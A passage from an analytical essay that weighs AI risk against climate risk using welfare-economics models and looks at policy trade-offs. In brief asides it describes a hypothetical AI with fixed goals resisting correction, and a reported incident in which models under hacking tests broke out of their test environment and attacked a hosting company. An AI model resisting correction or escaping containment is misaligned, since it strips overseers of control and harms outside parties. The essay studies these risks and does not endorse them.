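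How much these losses matter depends on relative risk aversion, *η*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck set *η* at 2, so halving people's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The welfare from consuming *C* is then −1/*C*. If society does nothing, welfare is −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5.

If society prevents one catastrophe by giving up a share *w* of consumption in both periods, welfare is −3/(1 − *w*). This equals −5, the welfare from preventing neither, when *w* is 40%, so society would give up at most 40% to prevent one. It would give up at most 60% to prevent both, which is less than double the amount for one. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would give up at most 33% to prevent it.

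Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption:

| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% and is worth 40%, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But preventing one catastrophe makes the future richer and reduces the harm the other would do. Preventing the second is then worth only 33%, less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

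This result holds only if prevention is very expensive. In the example, each project must cost between 33% and 40% of consumption, and below that range society should prevent both catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck put the cost of preventing a climate catastrophe at about 4%. Nobody knows what it would cost to make AI safe, but the cost would include any economic growth lost by delaying AI, which could be large.

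### When background risk raises the value of prevention

Economists call the danger from other catastrophes background risk. It has two opposite effects. A poorer society has less to lose, so halving its consumption destroys fewer goods. But each of those goods also matters more to it. The second effect is stronger only if relative risk aversion is above 1, as the same example shows for different values of *η*:

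| Relative risk aversion | Value of preventing one catastrophe alone | Value when the other also threatens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 39% | 48% |

Martin and Pindyck say that research in finance and macroeconomics generally puts the figure between 2 and 5. If that is right, a survivable AI disaster makes climate protection more valuable.

In their full model, catastrophes strike at random, can recur, and permanently reduce consumption by varying amounts. The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply. When *η* is 2, the benefit is *B* = *w*/(1 − *w*) and the cost is *K* = *τ*/(1 − *τ*), where *τ* is the share of consumption that prevention takes. If society is already preventing one catastrophe, it should prevent a second only if:

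*B*₂ / *K*₂ > 1 + *B*₁

Martin and Pindyck apply this rule to rough estimates for seven dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. They assume a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% annual chance of occurring and destroys 20% of consumption on average. When *η* is 2, preventing it is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.2. But preventing pandemics and nuclear terrorism raises the required ratio to 1.28, so society should not pay to prevent the climate catastrophe. When *η* is 4, preventing it is worth 18% of consumption and society should do so, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very severe losses.

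AI is not among the seven catastrophes. If an AI disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, destroyed 20% of consumption on average, and could not be prevented, the value of preventing the climate catastrophe in the model would rise from 4.8% to 5.5% when *η* is 2. This increase is modest, and uncertainty about risk aversion affects the value far more.

Neither danger is likely to disappear, but reducing either can still be very valuable. In the full model, if eliminating a catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption and *η* is 2, halving its likelihood is worth 25%, more than half as much.

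### When the other catastrophe would kill everyone

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to benefit from a cooler climate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains that a constant yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate, the rate at which future welfare loses weight in today's decisions. If the discount rate is 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 1%, a planner should use 3%.

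The extinction hazard alone gives these weights to climate damage in 2100, as seen from 2026:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Weight of damage in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.18%, equivalent to Ord's one in six per century | 87% |
| 1% | 48% |

The value of preventing climate damage in 2100 should be weighted by the chance that people will still exist then. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by that date should therefore value preventing that damage about 10% less, which is a weak reason to neglect the climate.

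The economist Nicholas Stern used extinction risk in this way in a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. The Stern Review argued that the welfare of future people matters as much as that of people today, and discounted it only because they might never exist. It set the rate at 0.1% a year, which implies about a 10% chance of extinction in a century. Many economists instead infer a discount rate from how people save and invest. At 2%, the low end of the range that Martin and Pindyck cite, welfare in 2100 counts only 23% as much as welfare today. This ethical disagreement can change the estimated value of preventing climate damage more than the risk of extinction from AI does.

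A constant hazard may also be a poor model of the risk from AI. If the danger comes mainly when people first build systems more capable than themselves, there might be a 10% chance of extinction in the 2030s and almost none afterwards. Climate damage in both 2100 and 2300 would then keep 90% of its weight. Under a constant hazard of 1% a year, damage in 2300 would keep only 6% of its weight, and the slow loss of an ice sheet would seem almost irrelevant.

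Reducing extinction risk makes protecting the climate more valuable, and vice versa. Suppose the future is worth 100 without climate damage and 80 with it, and AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction first. Preventing the climate damage is worth 18, or 20 if AI is already safe. Making AI safe is worth 8, or 10 if the climate is already protected. In Martin and Pindyck's example, by contrast, preventing one disaster reduces the value of preventing the other.

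### How faster growth changes the weight of climate damage

AI could also reduce the weight of future damage by making people richer. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out the basic relationship in 1928. Under the Ramsey rule, the value of a future unit of consumption falls each year at the rate:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the discount rate on welfare, including any extinction hazard, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. Suppose *δ* is 0.1%, as in the Stern Review, and *η* is 1.5. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a dollar of damage in 2100 counts for about 10 cents today. If AI raises growth to 4%, the same dollar counts for about 1 cent.

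If warming destroys a fixed share of output, the damage in dollars grows with the economy, so faster growth reduces its weight by about half instead of nine-tenths. The share destroyed would have to roughly double for the extra damage to outweigh the effect of growth. In general, if AI makes people *G* times richer than they would otherwise be, the share has to rise by a factor of more than *G* to the power *η* − 1. When *η* is 1, any increase in the share is enough.

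Damage in DICE rises with the square of temperature, so warming would have to increase from 3.4°C to about 4.8°C to double the damage. The DICE-AI scenario with similarly rapid growth reaches only 4.2°C by 2100. On these assumptions, AI-driven growth makes preventing climate damage in 2100 less valuable today, even though it makes the damage worse. The conclusion could change if warming passed a tipping point or slowed growth.

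The Ramsey rule also uses average growth, which doesn't show who gets richer. If AI raises incomes in California but not in rural Bangladesh, a flood that ruins a Bangladeshi farmer in 2100 will do as much harm as it would today. The discount rate for that loss should reflect growth in the farmer's income rather than the world average.

Growth might not happen. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes people ten times richer by 2100 and a 10% chance that an AI disaster leaves them half as rich as today. With *η* at 2, losing a tonne of grain would matter a hundredth as much as it does today in the rich future and four times as much in the poor one. About 98% of the expected benefit of saving the grain therefore comes from the poor future. This makes climate protection partly insurance against an AI disaster that people survive.

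### Catastrophes that kill part of the population

So far, the only harm counted from a survivable disaster has been lost consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, also count deaths, using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay people require to do a dangerous job. Estimates typically range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With *η* at 2, one death is as bad as an 88% cut in a living person's consumption, and the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a 41% cut in everyone's consumption.

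They apply the method to pandemics that have a 2% chance of striking each year and kill about 4% of people on average. With *η* at 3, preventing these pandemics is worth about 10% of consumption. The risk of severe recessions accounts for about 40% of that value, so without recessions, preventing pandemics would be worth about 6% of consumption. Preventing the recessions is worth 23% of consumption, and the risk of pandemics accounts for about 13% of that value.

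In this model, deaths make preventing economic damage more valuable, whereas an extinction hazard makes it less valuable. This is because the model counts the dead as if they were alive but very poor, so a recession still harms them. Martin and Pindyck interpret this as the value of the wealth people leave to others. That may be reasonable when most people survive, but it makes no sense for extinction, which leaves no heirs.

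The value of a statistical life is also an uncertain measure of the harm from mass death. Martin and Pindyck point out that people would probably pay much more to avoid certain death than their choices about small risks suggest. But adding up the individual values for all Americans gives about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. If a life is worth 3 times lifetime consumption instead of 7, the value of preventing pandemics falls by about half.

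### How much extinction risk is worth accepting for growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when the gains from AI justify a risk of extinction. In the 2023 working paper's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until another year of growth is no longer worth the added risk, which happens when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

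If *η* is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, and society should use the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 at a one in three risk of extinction. If *η* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start, because each year's growth is already worth less than the expected loss of life.

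Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about an AI that takes over economic decisions and either causes extinction immediately or raises growth to 30% a year. They assume a discount rate of 3%.

| Model | Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1 | 33% |
| Jones | 2 | 4% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.5 | 0.28% |
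| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 0.001% |

Risk aversion matters so much because when it is above 1, the welfare that consumption can provide has an upper limit. Even infinite wealth might then be only slightly better than a comfortable life, and so not worth much risk of losing everything.

Growiec and Prettner's very low figures for acceptable risk also depend on how they value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. With *η* at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The claim that society should accept almost no extinction risk for faster growth is therefore much less secure than the table suggests.

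Their case for spending more on AI safety is stronger. With *η* at 1, they calculate that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. It is so high partly because, at 30% growth, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would regain their starting level within seven years.

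Growiec and Prettner also describe how AI could cause extinction through climate change. An AI with fixed goals might pursue growth, then resist correction when people discovered that the resulting warming was dangerous. They find that society should never build such an AI if *η* is 1.5 and the extinction hazard keeps rising with consumption in this way. They assume this link between growth and extinction and do not estimate its strength.

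Jones's main exception is an AI that also saves lives. Longer lives keep their value even when people already have plenty to consume, so they can justify more risk than extra wealth can. Preventing climate deaths would count in the same way. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other extinction risks, but they think the danger from AI is probably much larger. They also think AI could increase those other risks, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen.

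The models also differ in how growth affects the weight of future deaths. In Jones's model with *η* at 2, losing a year of life in a world ten times richer is about 15% worse than losing one today. In Martin and Pindyck's model, it is only a tenth as bad as losing one today, because they fix the value of life at seven times consumption and each extra unit of consumption matters less to richer people. Martin and Pindyck cite evidence that the value of life rises about half as fast as income, which is slower than either model assumes. But that evidence is about what people pay for safety, so it cannot settle whether a death in 2100 should count for less because the victim would have been rich.

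### Whether the assumptions fit AI and climate change

Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes as random shocks that can recur, which describes earthquakes better than runaway AI or warming. They acknowledge that a climate catastrophe might happen only once and then get worse, and that its yearly chance probably increases over time, but their model makes it as likely in 2027 as in 2100. Humans might also lose control of AI only once and never regain it. The percentages for particular dangers depend on shocks being repeated, but the main argument about background risk does not, since each catastrophe in the two-period example happens only once.

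The models also treat the probabilities as known. Growiec and Prettner list experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes doom that range from under 0.01% to over 95%. For climate change, the hardest thing to estimate is the chance of extreme losses, which matters most when people are very risk-averse. With Martin and Pindyck's climate figures, the model has no finite answer if *η* is 5, because the worst outcomes outweigh all the others.

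Finally, the models assume a single planner who spends one budget for everyone. In practice, an AI company pays for its own safety tests, while governments, businesses and households pay for clean energy, so cancelling the tests would not fund climate protection. The two causes may still compete for political attention or public research money, but the sums involved are far below the third of consumption at which preventing both disasters becomes a mistake in the two-period example.

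Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to gamble on advanced AI. These people may be unusually willing to take risks, or feel forced to by their rivals. Jones points out that very poor people might also accept more risk in return for growth, because extra consumption would help them most. But the gamble would be worthwhile for them only if they received some of the gains, and many of them would also suffer most from any warming the growth caused.

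## The argument for hurrying AI to solve climate change

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep to its climate goals. ITPro reports that Schmidt expected the world to miss those goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". A month earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs AI might bring, in an essay quoted by Elsayed-Ali (2025). Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

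Schmidt argued only against constraining AI. The case for building it faster than people otherwise would has four premises:

1. The danger from climate change grows with every year of delay.
2. Advanced AI would sharply reduce that danger.
3. AI would arrive, and people would put its inventions to use, soon enough to matter.
4. The danger that haste adds is smaller than the danger it removes.
5. Therefore, people should hurry to build advanced AI.

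Someone can have great hopes for AI and still reject the fourth premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who similarly believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of several of the largest AI companies had joined the call by mid-September 2026.

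### State risk and step risk

This argument relies on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from making a change, and it is largely the same however long one waits before making it.

The argument for haste treats climate change as a state risk and advanced AI as the step risk that must be taken to escape it. A state risk grows with time, so a family living under an unstable cliff faces roughly twice the risk if they stay twice as long. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as crossing a rickety bridge that is the family's only way out. Waiting a year makes the crossing no safer unless someone repairs the bridge in the meantime.

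Because carbon dioxide accumulates, the warming it causes will remain after advanced AI arrives unless someone removes the gas. A year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.02°C. If advanced AI is built in 2035, people will still live with the warming caused before then. Building it a year sooner can therefore prevent at most roughly one more year's worth of climate damage.

### What a year's delay costs

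Stephen McAleese compared the two kinds of risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, written in 2022. The calculation has four steps:

1. If someone had built a superintelligent AI in 2022, it would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 10% is lower because it assumes that people will do a lot of safety work first.
2. Researchers would need about 50 years to make such an AI safe. If they progress steadily, each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point.
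3. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001% a year. Adding nuclear war, other environmental damage and natural dangers brings the total to about 0.003% a year.
4. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. For climate change alone, the ratio is 1,000.

McAleese acknowledges that the first two figures are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without changing the result for climate change. Delay would be the more dangerous choice only if safety research lowered the risk from AI by less than a thousandth of a percentage point a year. With Ord's highest figure for the indirect effects of climate change, 1% per century, the threshold would be a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

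The margin is much smaller for catastrophes that fall short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, causes other than AI account for roughly five percentage points of risk by 2100, or about 0.07 points a year if spread evenly. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.93%. That is still a small reduction, and offsetting the risk from climate change alone would require an even smaller one, because climate change is only one of those causes.

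### What would reverse the result

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asked how long to wait when both risks change over time. Let *p* be the risk of building advanced AI after waiting *t* years, and *b* the yearly hazard rate from everything AI would protect people against. The chance of coming through both is:

(1 − *p*) × e^(−*bt*)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success, 1 − *p*, grows at a faster yearly rate than *b*. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, both invented figures, and that a successful AI would remove the other danger completely:

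| Danger that AI would remove | Chance per century | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, Ord's direct estimate | 0.1% | 69 years |
| Climate change, Ord's highest indirect estimate | 1% | 46 years |
| Other new technologies, from Ord's estimates | 8% | 25 years |
| An invented danger of 1% a year | 63% | 1 year |

These waits are not forecasts or recommendations. They ignore all of AI's other benefits and assume that everyone can agree to wait. They show that climate risk would have to be far greater than Ord thinks for it alone to justify much haste. Binder considered humanity's gamble on AI more generally and was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

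The third row gives the best existential-risk case for haste, and it has little to do with the climate. McAleese reaches 8% by combining Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for dangers that nobody has identified or studied closely. If a safe superintelligence arrived before the technology for engineering pathogens spread widely, it might help people contain those pathogens. But AI could also help spread that technology, and hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe. McAleese therefore prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

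Delay could also make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so when it ended, more organisations could afford to build a powerful system, including some with no safety staff. McAleese also warns that people suffering from severe climate change may be desperate enough to try anything that might help. The argument for haste could therefore become more persuasive as warming gets worse, even if AI were no safer.

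### If only people alive today count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a much stronger case for speed by considering only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left to live on average, but they might have 1,400 if it cured ageing and disease. On these figures, building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

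In this simple version, the highest acceptable risk equals the share of all deaths that AI would prevent. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose climate change caused 5 million of those deaths, an invented figure, and AI prevented only those. The highest acceptable risk would then be 8% rather than 97%.

Even that 8% applies only to a choice between building AI now and never building it. A one-year delay would mean 5 million more deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.06 points. If AI could prevent all 62 million deaths, that threshold would rise to nearly 0.8 points, close to McAleese's guess of one point a year. Curing ageing is therefore a serious reason to hurry AI on Bostrom's assumptions, but saving the climate is not.

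When Bostrom allows for safety research, he finds that the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. It is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers could learn fastest during the pause because they would have the real system to study. This partly supports hurrying the research, but not the deployment on which any climate benefit depends. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes an earlier result that very long delays can be best for them if the delays reduce existential risk.

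### Whether faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can reduce total risk. Suppose an economy that runs on fossil fuels has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and takes 50 years to become clean. The total risk is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the economy becomes clean in 25 years and the risk falls to about 2.5%. Permanent stagnation would be worst, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to disaster if it never ends.

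Richer people also have more to lose and can give up some consumption more easily, so they may spend more on safety. The yearly risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as the economy grows, as local air pollution has done in many rich countries.

This is a good argument against halting all technological progress, but a much weaker one for hurrying AI alone, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safeguards improve at a fixed pace while other technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. They also assume that governments respond well to risk. In DICE-AI, by contrast, faster growth under weak climate policy led to more warming.

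The result also changes for step risks. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time needed to reach a given technology, so the total risk of getting there stays the same. If *ζ* is 1.5, doubling the speed raises that risk by about 41%, perhaps because engineers have less time to learn from one system before building the next. If *ζ* is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers it by about 29%.

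In the abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can have an upper limit when *ζ* is above 1. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI, so the theory can't show whether companies are already going too fast.

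### How slowing AI changes its own danger

Advanced AI is not purely a step risk. A system already in use can escape control in any month, so keeping it in use is a state risk as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both in the hazard rate:

hazard = [*h* + *k* × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each advance, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slowing down adds months of exposure to current models and does not by itself make the advances less dangerous, so it makes people safer only if *S* grows enough in the extra time.

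Gan tests this with a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety research lowers that chance to 15%. But if safety research achieves nothing, restricting capability research so that the same progress takes 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. With ordinary safety spending, pausing after about month 16 also raises the risk, because the current model is already hazardous and AI has little further to go before it surpasses top experts.

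Gan's equation has no term for climate change, but one is easy to add. In the scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to about 72%. By Ord's direct estimate, climate change adds less than one in a million to the risk during that month. If the risk without a pause were only 10%, the pause would still lower it to about 9.2%, a reduction thousands of times larger than the added climate risk.

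These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. People who favour speed could reasonably argue that researchers would learn little from a pause or that it would come too late, but neither objection depends on the climate.

### When AI might arrive and when the climate might tip

In January, Amodei predicted that AI would be as capable as humans within two years but would take longer to spread through society (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's reporter notes that Amodei has been more accurate about AI's capabilities than about their effects. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) criticises a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues that predicts AI will do all AI research and development by 2028. Forecasters on Metaculus are more cautious. In 2022, their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning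 AI with broadly human-level abilities, was 2041. It has since moved to 2033, and they give a one in four chance that AGI comes after 2045.

The dates for warming below assume that temperatures rise by 0.2°C per decade from today's 1.4°C:

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI, Amodei | By early 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues | 2028 |
| AGI, Metaculus median | 2033 |
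| Central estimate of the threshold for coral reefs, 1.2°C | Already passed |
| Warming of 1.5°C | About 2031 |
| Warming of 2°C | About 2056 |
| Loss of most of Greenland's ice, if it passes its threshold | 1,000 to 10,000 years later |

On these forecasts, advanced AI will probably arrive long before most of the damage from tipping points. That supports the third premise, but it also weakens the case for haste. If AGI is coming in 2028 anyway, hurrying can bring it forward by only a year or two, during which the world would warm by at most about 0.04°C. If AGI is decades away, there is more time to gain, but it is less clear that extra effort now would speed its arrival.

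If AI ended all emissions as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, getting it five years earlier would prevent about 0.1°C of warming. The sinking of water south and west of Greenland, one of the climate systems that could change fastest, may shut down at anywhere from 1.1°C to 3.8°C of warming. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, an extra 0.1°C has about a 4% chance of crossing it.

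A 4% chance of such a shutdown is serious because the shutdown could disrupt European weather and harvests within decades. Suppose, however, that waiting five years would lower the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point. Haste would then be justified only if the shutdown did at least a quarter as much harm as human extinction, which is equivalent to about 2 billion deaths if we count only people alive today. Including several tipping points could strengthen the case for haste, whereas a gradual cut in emissions would weaken it.

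### What AI would have to supply

Schmidt himself attributes the missed climate goals to people not being organised to meet them. That is mostly a political failure, and better technology does not make governments keep their promises. Inventions help most when they remove the need for political effort, for example by making clean steel so cheap that mills switch to it without a subsidy.

Missing knowledge may matter most in removing carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's most ambitious path for returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 requires removing about 320 billion tonnes. At an illustrative price of $200 a tonne, this would cost $64 trillion. If AI helped engineers lower the price to $50, it would cost $16 trillion. But removing the gas over 50 years would still require building an industry that could handle 6.4 billion tonnes a year, about a sixth of today's emissions. Suppliers would also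 earn nothing from this work unless governments created a market for it.

Elsewhere, the main obstacle is often slow construction, as in Campiglio and colleagues' model. Bostrom expects a similar delay in medicine, where even very capable AI would not quickly lower death rates because new treatments need trials and then years to reach the whole world. A reactor design needs safety approval and a building site, so an AI that finished the design in an afternoon might bring the first power station forward by only a few years.

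AI that could also do physical work might change this. Robots could build factories that made more robots, and clean energy might then spread much faster than it ever has. But this assumes an AI with wide control over industry, which is close to the kind of system that could do the most damage if people lost control of it. Less autonomous tools would be safer, but existing applications would cut energy emissions by only about 5% even if everyone adopted them. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the more AI can do for the climate without human help, the more dangerous it could be to build in a hurry.

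Specialised models for power grids or battery materials avoid this conflict, and hurrying them does not require hurrying general AI.

### The case that AGI is not near

Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the argument because they see little reason to think that AGI, even if it could solve the climate crisis, would arrive in time. They contend that nobody knows how to build AGI, so the belief that it is close is speculation, and any rational estimate of the chance that it destroys humanity should be minuscule. Progress could stall for lack of data or better hardware, or because it requires a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made. Meanwhile, companies racing to build AGI will burn more fossil fuel and could bring the world closer to climate tipping points.

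The predictions for 2028 don't come with a reliable plan, which makes the date uncertain but doesn't make an early date nearly impossible. Engineers often build things before they fully understand them, and AI developers did not know in advance which skills larger language models would acquire.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how. But programmers wrote chess programs that play far better than they do, so a system can exceed its makers' abilities. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve. They are still much weaker at inventing new ways to train AI, which is a real reason to doubt the 2028 date but not enough to support a minuscule probability.

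The same scepticism applies to an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI for removing safeguards and supervising the models badly, and they object to saying that the models "went rogue", because software has no intentions. They may be right about who was responsible, but a system can do great harm without intending to, and a company in a hurry is more likely to repeat OpenAI's mistakes.

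Hattiangadi and colleagues' warning about emissions is hard to reconcile with their view of AI. If AI remains an ordinary technology, the IEA's central projection for data centres implies only about 0.01°C of extra warming by 2100. In DICE-AI, AI adds as much as 0.8°C, but only if it transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. They could still argue that companies will waste energy on a goal they never reach, and that hope of a technical solution will weaken the will to cut emissions now. Schmidt's remark, which treats the climate goals as already lost, reflects that attitude.

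## What the interaction implies for policy

Governments that hope AI will solve climate change can become less willing to cut emissions, and fear of warming can become an excuse to build AI carelessly. To avoid both mistakes, governments need to check how each policy affects both risks. Some policies lower both, as improving relations between the great powers probably would. Others, such as closing an old coal plant, lower one and barely affect the other. The rest lower one but raise the other. Solar geoengineering, for example, would limit warming but could make an AI disaster harder to survive.

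### Weighing one risk against another

John Graham, a policy analyst, and Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, developed a method for such trade-offs in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. Their method, risk-risk analysis, has four steps:

1. Identify the target risk, which the policy aims to reduce.
2. Look for countervailing risks, which the policy would create or increase.
3. Compare them by likelihood, severity, strength of evidence, timing and the people they would affect.
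4. Search for another policy that reduces the target risk without the side effect, or that reduces both risks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9% but raises the risk of a climate catastrophe from 2% to 2.1%. If the risks are independent, the total risk of at least one catastrophe falls from 11.8% to 10.9%. Climate risk would have to rise to about 3.1% to cancel the benefit. Policymakers also need to ask who bears the added risk, since the people who suffer most from the extra heat may gain little from AI.

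This table applies the method to four policies:

| Policy | Climate risk | AI risk | What the classification assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price that covers data centres | Lower | Little change | Investment in advanced AI hardly responds to climate policy |
| Clean-power requirement for new computing | Slightly lower | Little change | The power comes from additional clean plants |
| Slowdown of frontier AI | Little change | Lower | People use the time to make AI safer |
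| Food reserves | Lower | Lower | Some AI disasters leave survivors who can distribute the food |

A carbon price gives companies a reason to buy cleaner electricity. By the IEA's figures, data centres cause about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour. At $100 a tonne, a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would pay about $325 million. If we assume, using an invented figure, that its building and chips cost $5 billion a year over their lifetimes, the carbon price would add 6.5% to that. This might change which power plant a company builds, but probably not whether it trains its next model. In DICE-AI, the optimal carbon tax removes nearly all of AI's climate costs, but that tax covers the whole economy, and a price on data centres alone would do far less.

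DICE-AI suggests that strict climate policy should draw more investment into AI. If it did, and companies spent the money on systems that people might fail to control, a carbon price would lower climate risk but raise the risk from AI.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that data centres must switch to clean power and not "shift costs to vulnerable communities", according to Rediff's *AI Offers Climate Solutions But Poses Environmental Risks* (2026). Sathuluri and Tedesco (2025), in *Using energy-hungry AI to detect climate tipping points is a paradox*, warn that computing could use up renewable electricity that would otherwise replace fossil fuels elsewhere. A clean-power rule that companies could meet by buying from existing plants would therefore leave climate risk unchanged. On the IEA's central projection, even a perfect rule would prevent only about 0.01°C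 of warming by 2100. It could prevent more if the demand it guaranteed made new kinds of clean power plants cheaper for everyone.

Sathuluri and Tedesco also want carbon budgets for AI systems that monitor climate tipping points. They report that training GPT-3, an early large language model, emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits that much in less than half a second. A budget for monitoring systems would therefore hardly affect the climate, and it could do harm if it delayed a useful warning.

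Slowing frontier AI (the most capable systems) would add little climate risk, and might lower it if AI-driven growth would otherwise have raised emissions. A slowdown would fail in its main aim if nobody used the extra time for safety work. It would lower AI risk but raise climate risk if advanced AI could quickly end most emissions and the climate were close to a tipping point.

Food reserves could help people survive either kind of disaster. At 200 kilograms of grain per person, feeding 800 million people for a year would take 160 million tonnes. At an illustrative $250 a tonne, the grain would cost $40 billion, plus storage. Governments would have to buy it gradually, because a sudden purchase would raise prices for the poor people the reserve was meant to protect. The reserve would not help if AI killed everyone, so people who think extinction is the only serious danger from AI should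 count it only as a climate policy.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) lists food stockpiles as a response to nuclear war, but lists no response or recovery measures for AI because the possible outcomes are too uncertain. That seems too cautious, since people whose food supply has failed need grain whether the cause was a cyberattack or a drought. Willis and colleagues say elsewhere that stronger societies and civil defence would help against many global catastrophic risks, and possibly all of them.

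### What governments and international bodies do

The UN Environment Assembly, the UN's highest decision-making body on the environment, adopted its first resolution on AI on 12 December 2025. According to IISD's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), the resolution encourages countries to use AI to help the environment while minimising the damage AI does to it. It also asks UNEP to publish a report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, if money is available. It does not require any country or company to cut emissions.

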